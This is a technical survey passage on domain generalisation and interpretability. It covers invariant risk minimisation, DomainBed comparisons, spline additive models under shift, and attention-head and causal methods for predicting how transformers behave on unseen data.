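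### Patterns that hold in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pastures, and 90% of those from another do. Engineers usually pool and shuffle their data, which hides the difference. If they keep the two sets apart, they can see that the link between cows and grass varies, so it may fail elsewhere.

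Let $R^e(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ in environment $e$. A team has data from a few training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$, but wants a model that works across a larger set, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$. Arjovsky and colleagues express the goal as minimising the error in the worst of these environments,

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R^e(f).$$

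The team has to assume that something stays the same between the environments it has and the ones it lacks. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the relation between an outcome and its causes stays the same. In their example, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance of $X_1$ is $\sigma^2$, as is that of the noise added to produce $Y$, and it differs between environments. The noise added to produce $X_2$ always has a variance of 1. Linear regression then gives these weights for predicting $Y$:

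| Inputs used | Weights when $\sigma^2=10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Using both inputs gives the smallest training error, but only the weight in the first row is the same in both environments. If a faulty sensor later reports $X_2$ as a million, the model that uses $X_1$ alone is unaffected and the other two are useless.

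Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) extends this idea to networks. It divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for a representation for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{where}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)=\min_{v}R^e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{in each training environment }e.$$

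Here $v$ ranges over every classifier that could take the place of $w$. Solving the problem directly is hard, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier for each environment again and again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big).$$

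Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies the model's output. The gradient shows whether scaling the output up or down would lower the error in an environment. If the gradient is zero in every environment, rescaling the output would not lower the error in any of them.

### Digits whose colour misleads

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the red and green digits that Ye and colleagues later used to illustrate correlation shift. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1, but a quarter of the labels are then switched at random, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

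The penalty works because the colour rule needs a different level of confidence in each training environment. A model that uses only colour and is right 85% of the time overall does best with log odds of $\log(0.85/0.15)=1.73$, which is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. The gradients are $1.73\times(0.85-0.80)=0.087$ and $1.73\times(0.85-0.90)=-0.087$, and their squares add up to 0.015. For a model that uses only shape, log odds of $\log 3=1.10$ are right in both environments, so the penalty is zero. The total error, measured by the usual logarithmic loss, is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, so ordinary training selects colour. With $\lambda=100$, the penalty raises the total for colour to 2.35, so training selects shape instead.

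| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

For the last row, the researchers removed the colour themselves because they knew it would mislead. A person might do the same after noticing that an interpretable model relied on colour. IRM came within about six points of that result without anyone inspecting a model, but it needed training data sorted into environments in which the unreliable pattern varied. If colour had predicted the label 85% of the time in both environments, the penalty would also have been zero for a predictor based on colour.

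The method is also less dependable than this experiment suggests. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a problem with two-bit inputs on which IRMv1 fails, and reproduces the failure with networks trained on coloured digits. IRMv1 fails because it replaces the full condition with a penalty that is not equivalent to it. As a result, according to the paper, IRM can generalise worse to new environments than ordinary training.

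### How much the specialised methods help

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testing system called DomainBed. The researchers used it to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM, on seven collections of images. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the one held out. With repetitions, they trained 45,900 networks.

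No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Ordinary training also beat the previously published results for other methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that it did so because of a larger network, careful tuning and heavy data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, a network trained on randomly recoloured images cannot rely much on colour.

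The results also depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings, such as $\lambda$.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | Ordinary training, all seven collections | IRM, all seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training domain left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
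| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers chose its settings using images from the test domain. In the original experiment, the setting that made IRM ignore colour lowered accuracy in the training environments from 87% to 71%, so an engineer who had only those environments would reject it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They also noted that each method, including ordinary training, relies on an assumption about the new domain that nobody can test in advance.

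The coloured-digit scores in the table average over three held-out domains, and in two of them the usual link between colour and label still holds. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the domains separately. In the one where the link is reversed, ordinary training scored 21.1% and thirteen specialised methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%. The paper's new method reached 59.9%, so improvement on this particular problem is possible.

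DomainBed's 2020 result covers nine methods on images, so it does not rule out better methods since. Researchers have also broadened the benchmarks. Dimitriadis and colleagues list several in their 2026 review, including two collections for language and WILDS, which covers real shifts in medical images, satellite pictures and text. Ye and colleagues published OoDBench+, an extended version of their own benchmark, in March 2026. Tables of numbers have received much less attention, although most applied work uses them. One exception is TableShift, a set of 15 classification tasks, but its results mainly concern deep networks and general-purpose methods for robustness. Dimitriadis and colleagues conclude that whether interpretable models generalise differently from black boxes "remains largely unanswered".

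### When one domain is transferable to another

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, give a formal definition of transferability. It applies to a pair of domains and a set of permitted models, whereas Lipton used the word for something people want from a single model. Let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error of a model $h$ on a source domain $S$ and a target domain $T$. For a set of permitted models $\mathcal{H}$, the models within $\delta$ of the best possible error on a domain $D$ are

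$$\operatorname{argmin}(\epsilon_D,\delta)=\Big\{h\in\mathcal{H}:\epsilon_D(h)\le\inf_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\epsilon_D(h')+\delta\Big\}.$$

The source is $(\delta_S,\delta_T)$-transferable to the target if

$$\operatorname{argmin}(\epsilon_S,\delta_S)\subseteq\operatorname{argmin}(\epsilon_T,\delta_T).$$

In other words, every model that is nearly the best on the source must also be nearly the best on the target. To measure how far a pair of domains falls short, Zhang and colleagues compare how much worse than the best a model is on each domain, and take the largest difference over a set of models $\Gamma$:

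$$T_\Gamma(S\Vert T)=\sup_{h\in\Gamma}\Big[\big(\epsilon_T(h)-\epsilon_T^*\big)-\big(\epsilon_S(h)-\epsilon_S^*\big)\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon_S^*$ and $\epsilon_T^*$ are the lowest errors that any model in $\Gamma$ achieves on the two domains. Rearranging gives a limit on the target error,

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T^*-\epsilon_S^*+T_\Gamma(S\Vert T).$$

Suppose the only permitted models for the coloured digits are the colour rule and the shape rule. In the pooled training data their errors are 15% and 25%, and in the test environment they are 90% and 25%. The colour rule has the lower error on the source, but its error on the target is 65 points higher than the shape rule's, so the transfer measure is 0.65. The limit on the colour rule's target error is $0.15+0.25-0.15+0.65=0.90$, which equals its actual error. If the images are grey, only the shape rule remains and the measure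 is zero. Whether the two environments are transferable therefore depends on which models are permitted.

Two domains can also look very different and still be transferable. In an example from the paper, inputs range from −1 to 1 and negative inputs always have the positive label. Positive cases make up 10% of the source and 90% of the target. A classifier that puts the boundary at −0.05 instead of 0 misclassifies 0.5% of the source and 4.5% of the target. Classifiers that are nearly right on one domain stay nearly right on the other, because the correct boundary is the same in both.

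The definition does not refer to what a person understands. Zhang and colleagues require every near-optimal model to transfer because an engineer who has only labelled source data cannot tell which of two equally accurate models will transfer better. Interpretation might help the engineer choose. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people used explanations of two text classifiers to recognise that the one with the lower test score would do better on web pages.

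Zhang and colleagues applied their measure to networks trained by existing methods and found that many had not learned transferable features. Small changes to a trained classifier's parameters could leave its accuracy high on the source but reduce it sharply on the target. This also happened with ordinary training. They then designed a training method that searches for such classifiers and adjusts the features to prevent the drop. They report that this method, which also does not require anyone to read the network, gave consistent improvements on several benchmarks.

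### A spline model against boosted trees

Dimitriadis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that interpretable models might transfer better. They compared a new version of the GA2M, the kind of additive model that learned the asthma pattern, with LightGBM, a popular black box that adds up many decision trees. Their GA2M has a curve for every input and a surface for every pair of inputs. It builds the curves from splines, which are short segments joined at fixed points.

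They first checked ordinary accuracy on 300 datasets. The spline model ranked 11th of 29 methods for predicting quantities and 7th of 32 for each of two kinds of classification, which put it in the same range as LightGBM and other leading methods.

To test transfer, the researchers used 40 regression datasets with only numerical inputs. They cut a region out of the middle of each dataset, trained models on the data outside it and tested them on the data inside. An evolutionary search adjusted the region to make its points as hard as possible for a simple learner trained on the rest to predict. This is a diversity shift, since the training data contain nothing from the test region.

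They measured performance by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For each dataset they calculated

$$\Delta\Delta=\big(R^2_{\text{spline, shifted}}-R^2_{\text{spline, ordinary}}\big)-\big(R^2_{\text{LightGBM, shifted}}-R^2_{\text{LightGBM, ordinary}}\big),$$

which is positive if the spline model lost less. They left out 18 datasets, on which both models failed under the shift, both still did very well, or neither had learned the ordinary data properly.

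On the remaining 22 datasets, $\Delta\Delta$ averaged 0.247, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the datasets, gave $p=0.006$, and a t-test gave $p=0.023$. The spline model lost less on 18 of the 22.

The average overstates the typical benefit. The median is only 0.12, and two datasets account for more than 60% of the total. On one of them, which records American interest rates and other financial figures, the spline model kept an $R^2$ of 0.90 while LightGBM fell to −0.28. The other, on laptop prices, contributed the most, but neither model was useful there, with the spline model scoring −0.01 and LightGBM −2.36. The researchers' own rule excludes datasets where neither model scored above zero under the shift, so they should have left this one out. Without it, the average falls to 0.16, and a t-test would give a $p$ of about 0.03.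 The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the spline model still wins on 17 of 21 datasets, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time if each model were equally likely to win.

The exclusions also hide the spline model's worst failures. On two datasets about computer processors, its $R^2$ fell from about 0.98 to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's fell to about −5.5. Excluding these datasets is defensible because neither model was usable on them, but someone deploying a model might care a great deal about how large its errors are.

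The choice of learner used to build the splits may also have affected the results. The researchers used nearest neighbours, which predicts by averaging the most similar training examples, for 28 of the 40 datasets and support-vector regression for the other 12. LightGBM may also predict poorly in regions where averaging nearby examples fails, because its predictions move in steps and there is no training data inside the gap to determine where the steps should go. Among the 22 datasets, $\Delta\Delta$ averaged 0.31 for the 16 splits built against nearest neighbours and 0.07 for the six built against support-vector regression, which include both processor datasets. Six datasets are too few to be sure, but the advantage may depend partly on how the researchers constructed the shift. They chose nearest neighbours where they could because they thought it would bias the comparison least, and they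 acknowledge that the choice of learner affects which datasets become hard.

### Why a spline model might cope with a gap

Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute the result to the model's smoothness and to its use of one or two inputs at a time. A smooth curve can bridge a gap between two groups of data in a plausible way. Adding up terms that each use one or two inputs helps because the data may cover each input or pair well but lack some larger combination of them.

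Suppose a table of rents lists small flats at 900 a month in the centre and 600 in the suburbs, and medium flats at 1,200 in the centre, but has no medium flats in the suburbs. An additive model learns that a medium flat costs 300 more than a small one, so it predicts 900 for a medium flat in the suburbs. A nearest-neighbour method has to copy the rent of some other flat, such as 600 or 1,200. The additive prediction will be right if size adds the same amount everywhere, but wrong if suburban tenants pay less for extra space.

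This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by making the model rougher or less additive and repeating the comparison. The model's training formula includes a penalty for rough curves, but they set its weight to zero, so any smoothness came from the splines and from other restrictions on the weights. Some of the surfaces still had sharp bends where there were no data.

The researchers also did not measure how well people could understand the models. The spline model is decomposable, but for a table with 20 inputs it has 20 curves and 190 surfaces, far more than the 56 terms of the pneumonia GA2M. A version with only the curves would be easier to read, but they report that it performed worse.

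### Readable models that differ under shift

If readability itself made models robust, equally readable models should be about equally robust. In *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used 216 datasets to test sixteen methods they classed as interpretable. For the 137 datasets that involve predicting a quantity, they created a shift by sorting the examples by outcome, holding out one quarter of the range for testing and training on the rest.

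Under this shift, plain linear regression and single decision trees fell in the rankings, while Lasso, generalised linear models and nearest neighbours rose. Linear regression and Lasso both produce a weighted sum, but Lasso's is shorter and easier to work through, so this pair fits the idea that readable models transfer better. Decision trees do not fit it, because they were among the models that fell furthest, even though people in the study by Slack and colleagues simulated them more accurately than any other model.

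These changes in rank do not show how much accuracy each model lost. Billa and colleagues also included no black boxes, so an opaque model might have done better or worse than all the models they tested. Their results do show that "interpretable" is too broad a category to predict how a model will respond to a shift.

A study of decision trees complicates the picture further. Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference*, trained a neural network to construct trees, with a preference for short ones. The prior probability of a tree $T$ with $n(T)$ questions was proportional to

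$$e^{-\beta\,n(T)},$$

so that each extra question had to earn its place by fitting the data better. The researchers combined 1,000 of these trees and tested them on records of diabetes patients, with a shift in either body mass index (BMI) or age.

| Model | BMI, ordinary | BMI, shifted | Age, ordinary | Age, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short trees | 94% | 75.5% | 92.5% | 70% |
| Random forest | 80.3% | 63.7% | 86.3% | 66% |

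The random forest, which also combines 1,000 trees, did best under both shifts among the seven methods used for comparison. The short trees were clearly more accurate than the random forest after the shifts, but they had been more accurate before them too. Their accuracy fell by 18.5 points under the BMI shift and 22.5 under the age shift, while the random forest's fell by about 17 and 20. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared drops in accuracy, so by their measure the short trees would do slightly worse.

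Mahfoud and colleagues also found that increasing the number of trees from 100 to 1,000 improved performance under both shifts. A person can easily follow one short tree, but working through 1,000 would take ten times as long as working through 100. In this case, the model became less simulatable as it transferred better.

### Training a network to look at the object

Readability has a different meaning in work on image classifiers, where researchers judge networks by their saliency maps. In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization* (2020), Zunino, Bargal and colleagues tried to train a network to be more explainable and then measured whether it transferred better.

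They trained it on about 25,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as horses and skateboards, for which people had already outlined the objects. In every fifth pass through the data, the computer made a saliency map for the correct class of each photograph and checked whether its brightest point fell on the object. If it did, the computer kept the network's activity in the highlighted area and blocked the rest. Otherwise it used the human outline instead and blocked everything outside it. With $g$ for the outline, $s$ for the saliency map and $a$ for the activity in the last layer that preserves positions, the step at each position $(j,k)$ was

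$$a_{jk}\leftarrow m_{jk}\,a_{jk},\qquad m_{jk}=\begin{cases}\mathbf{1}[s_{jk}>0]&\text{if the peak of }s\text{ lies on the object}\\ g_{jk}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers tested the network on six kinds of image that were not in its training data: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. It did better than an ordinarily trained network on all six, with an average relative improvement of 2.56%. Its average accuracy was about 51%, so the gain was little more than one percentage point. On new photographs like those in the training set, the two networks were practically equal, at 62.04% and 61.87%. The researchers saw a similar pattern with a second set of training photographs and when they combined the method with data augmentation.

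The researchers measured explainability by how often the brightest point of the map fell on the object in photographs that the network classified correctly. By this measure the new network did better on 1,321 of the roughly 16,000 validation images. They showed both maps for these images to 190 people online and asked which better explained the presence of the object, collecting ten votes per image. One map won a majority for 1,096 images, and the new network's map won 887 of these. The result confirms that people like maps that highlight the object, but it doesn't show how the maps compare on the other validation images, because people saw only images on which the automatic measure already favoured the new network.

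The measure also scores a truthful explanation as bad if the network relies on the background. LIME explained the wolf classifier well by highlighting snow, but Zunino and colleagues would have given that explanation no credit, because snow is not part of the wolf. In effect, they measured whether a network uses the object, which is a good way to cope with new backgrounds. Their definition of explainability therefore already includes something that helps transfer, much as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues made transferability a property of explainable models.

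The human outlines may also have caused the improvement, because they mark which part of each image matters and the class labels alone do not. A network trained to use this information might transfer better even if nobody made a saliency map. The researchers also warn against applying the method all the time, because the network would then ignore context completely and become less accurate on both familiar and unseen kinds of image. So by their account, pushing the network further towards what they call explainability would eventually make it transfer worse.

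Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, used explanation methods to train networks. One method uses activation maps to make a network draw on a diverse set of features. Others make it classify images by comparing them with learned prototypes. Schmidt tested the methods within DomainBed and reports state-of-the-art results on some datasets. Here too the explanation methods restrict training, so the networks could transfer better whether or not a person looks at the maps or prototypes.

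### One constraint with two effects

These studies don't show whether readability contributes to transfer or is only correlated with it. A restriction such as smoothness could make a model's curves easier to read and also make its predictions more accurate where there are gaps in the data. Readability and transfer would then be correlated across many models even though neither caused the other.

There is a simple argument that readability by itself does not affect how well a finished model transfers. If a programmer rewrote the spline model as an unreadable program that gave the same output for every input, its error on any new distribution would stay the same, because error depends only on the outputs. Whatever helped the spline model must therefore lie in the function that training selected, not in how it was written down. A person who reads the model can still improve transfer by editing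 it, but this changes the outputs.

Rudin defined interpretable models by the constraints on their form, and someone who accepts that definition could reply that interpretability is the restriction. On this view, interpretability itself helps such models cope with some shifts, and an engineer who chooses a spline model gets the benefit whatever its cause. The reply is reasonable practical advice for data that resemble these tables. It is less helpful to an engineer deciding whether to give up an opaque model, because the same restriction might be imposed on that model.

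Separating the two would require models that are readable without being smooth, and smooth without being readable.

| | Predictions change smoothly | Predictions jump |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Spline GA2M | GA2M built from trees, small decision tree |
| Opaque | Neural network with a penalty for roughness | LightGBM |

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared the models in the top left and bottom right of this table, which differ in both readability and smoothness. If researchers tested all four kinds on the same splits and both smooth models performed well, smoothness would be the better explanation. If both readable models performed well instead, the better explanation would be additivity or something else they share, and the next step would be to build an opaque model with that feature.

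The answer could also differ for correlation shift, which the comparison did not cover. In the toy table whose column $C$ matches the output $\cos(X)$ only during training, an additive model can fit the data with a wavy curve for $X$ or a straight line for $C$. The straight line is smoother and needs fewer knots, so a preference for smooth, simple curves would favour the shortcut. Anyone who looked at the plots would see the line for $C$, but would have to know where that column came from to realise that it was a problem.

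## Predicting a model's behaviour on unseen data from its attention patterns

An additive model has plots that show which inputs it relies on, but a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, doesn't. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether people could still use a transformer's internal workings on familiar data to predict which of two rules it would follow on unfamiliar data.

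Researchers usually test an interpretation by altering a model's internals and checking whether the output changes as expected. Li and colleagues proposed judging an interpretation by how well researchers can use it to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, which treats transfer as a test of the interpretation.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

The models had to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The equal-count rule labels the string true if

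$$o(n)=c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened for it:

$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every }j.$$

| String | Equal counts | Proper nesting | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training data |
| `()))` | False | False | Training data |
| `())(` | True | False | Unfamiliar data only |

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could label them all correctly using either rule. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal counts and improper nesting. They measured how often each model gave the answer that the nesting rule requires, so a model that only counts scores 0% and one that only checks nesting scores 100%.

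They trained 270 small transformers, varying the number of layers from one to three, the number of attention heads, the initial weights, the order of the training data and the weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. All the models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their accuracy on unfamiliar strings varied widely. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0% on the unfamiliar strings, and 61 of these had a single layer. The 28 models that scored at least 90% all had two or three layers, and only three of them followed the nesting rule without exception.

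Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed a rule that the researchers had not planned. These models labelled an unfamiliar string true if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Some models that ended up counting also seemed to use the rule earlier in training.

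Li and colleagues' conclusion that models cluster around systematic rules describes the one-layer models better than the deeper ones. By their count, at least 130 of the 180 deeper models scored between 10% and 90%, so many applied neither rule consistently.

### Heads that track violations

A transformer stores a list of numbers for each symbol and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every position a set of weights over itself and the positions before it. If $v_j$ is the information a head takes from position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives it, the head passes on

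$$\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}=1.$$

These models output their label at an end-of-string marker, so Li and colleagues studied the attention weights $a(j)$ from that marker to each bracket.

A position violates nesting if $o(j)<c(j)$. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold $t$ separates the violations from all the other positions, meaning that either

$$a(j)\ge t\ \text{ exactly when }\ o(j)<c(j)$$

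or the same holds with the two groups swapped. In the string `())(((`, only the third position is a violation. If a head gives that position a weight of 0.40 and the other brackets between 0.04 and 0.08, a threshold of 0.1 separates them. If it also gives the first bracket 0.45, no threshold works. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

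They looked for such heads using familiar strings only. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one hierarchical head gave the nesting answer for more than half of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68% of the models that favoured the nesting answer had such a head, so this test missed many of them. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned to nest.

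The researchers also compared three ways of predicting whether a held-out model belonged to the nesting cluster. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Predictor | Models set aside at random | Models sharing one depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

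For models set aside at random, the training settings predicted the rule better than the heads did. Li and colleagues stress that the settings fell to chance when they set aside a whole group with the same depth and weight decay. That was inevitable, because a predictor based on depth and weight decay can't distinguish models that share both. The second column is still useful because it shows that the heads carry information the settings cannot provide about models trained in the same way.

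The attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position that receives attention, did slightly better than the heads. Calculating them requires no knowledge of nesting, so a successful forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster understands the model. The hierarchical head has the advantage that a person can see why it might be associated with the nesting rule.

### Forming questions

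In the second experiment, the models had to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this answer by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" but the hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

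Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers of the same design, each with about 19 million parameters, that differed essentially only in their random starting points and data order. All of them were perfect on familiar sentences, where the two rules agree. The researchers searched the first three layers for heads that, on at least 80% of familiar sentences, gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention just before the model began its question.

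They found such heads in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of these 59 favoured the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences. The heads were present in 85% of the models that favoured it. These percentages imply that 45 of the 59 models with the head favoured the rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. An engineer therefore learns more from not finding a head, which lowers the probability that a model favours the rule from about 67% to 40%, than from finding one, which raises it only to 76%.

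### Disabling the heads

To test whether hierarchical heads help a model apply the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions, which erases any pattern. They distinguished violation-detecting heads, which always attend to violations, from sign-matching heads, which attend to violations if the last bracket is a violation and to the remaining positions otherwise.

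Disabling attention lowered the nesting scores of models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but raised the scores of models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads occur alongside the nesting rule but interfere with it. The researchers saw the same pattern, usually with smaller effects, when they disabled one head at a time.

All the unfamiliar strings have equal counts, so the last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the positions without violations, which might give later layers much the same information as a valid string would. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a by-product of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

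The reversal appears when the researchers sort heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster has not yet observed. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling attention tended to lower the nesting scores of models with either type of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations on unfamiliar ones, which may account for some of the difference. Many of the heads that made the forecast possible may therefore have supported the rule after all.

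In the question experiment, disabling the heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads predicted the rule but had no measurable effect on it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

Disabling attention in the bracket models affected familiar and unfamiliar strings very differently. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues think backup mechanisms may compensate on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Counting is also enough to label every familiar string correctly, so a model that loses track of nesting can still get them right. Either way, an engineer who disables a head and sees no change on familiar data has little reason to conclude that the head does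 nothing.

### Whether a forecast needs a mechanism

Li and colleagues defend their approach with instrumentalism, an old position in the philosophy of science which holds that the purpose of a theory is to predict what we observe, whether or not the things it describes exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* gives the example of Cardinal Bellarmine, who treated Copernicus's astronomy as a useful instrument, whereas Galileo believed that the planets really orbit the Sun. Realists like Galileo think that well-confirmed theories are approximately true, and often add that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle.

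Li and colleagues treat the hierarchical pattern as a trace left by the rule a model has learned, and consider it good enough if it supports accurate forecasts. They compare this to genetics, where researchers use correlations to link red hair with a person's response to painkillers. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024), Kaufmann, Li and colleagues had already used an earlier version of the bracket experiment to argue that causal intervention is not the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour.

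A realist can reply that such a forecast may fail when conditions change again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 of 100 models learn to nest and the other 25 learn to count. If 51 of the nesting models and two of the counting models develop a hierarchical head, a model with the head has a 96% chance of nesting. If a new training procedure then raises the number of counting models with the head from two to 15, the chance drops to 51 out of 66, or 77%. The head looks the same as before, and no one could have predicted the change from the original models alone, but someone who knew why the head had accompanied the nesting rule might have anticipated it.

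Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the objection more precise by asking what each kind of evidence supports. If certain activations are stronger whenever a language model refuses a request, researchers can use them to detect refusals, but cannot conclude that the model uses those activations to refuse. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown an effect under the conditions tested, which might not carry over to new ways of tricking the model. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can specify when such a result should generalise.

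Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also give the objection a more philosophical form in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. For example, two programs could check whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, one by counting each kind and comparing the totals, the other by crossing out brackets in pairs. A description of the first program would predict every output of the second, but would be wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations which don't describe real parts of a model can provide useful rules of thumb, but they don't count them as mechanistic interpretability.

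The bracket experiment partly answers the instrumentalist. The weak correlation of 0.24 suggests that a mechanism identified on familiar data can also change its role, so causal evidence from one setting has to be tested again in the next. How much someone needs to know about the mechanism depends on what they plan to do. An engineer choosing among models from a single training procedure could reasonably rely on the attention heads, but one who wanted to make a model apply the nesting rule more reliably might strengthen its sign-matching heads and make it less reliable.

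### Predicting individual mistakes

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides the best evidence that causal knowledge improves forecasts. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a particular question correctly. They used five tasks and changed each in two ways, such as by rephrasing the question or adding typing errors, without changing the rule that determined the right answer.

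In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. An algorithm for this checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, and outputs yes if both are true. The researchers first look for a part of the model's internal representation that acts like a step in such an algorithm. To confirm this, they copy that part's value from the model's run on one question into its run on another, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

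Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, repeats this swap for each new question. Suppose the relevant part records whether the price is above the lower bound. The researchers take its value from the new question and insert it while the model processes $k$ earlier questions that it answered correctly. If an earlier price was too low and the inserted value means "above the lower bound", the answer should change from no to yes. The score for the new question $x$ is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted,

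$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer }i\text{ after the swap}=\text{answer the algorithm predicts}\big].$$

A low score suggests that the model did not carry out the step properly for the new question, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with classifiers trained to detect errors using internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changed tasks and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows results for three of the ten tasks. Where a method had several versions, the table shows the best one.

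| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Classifier on the last symbol of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Working out who received something, different language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Following an instruction, increased length | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

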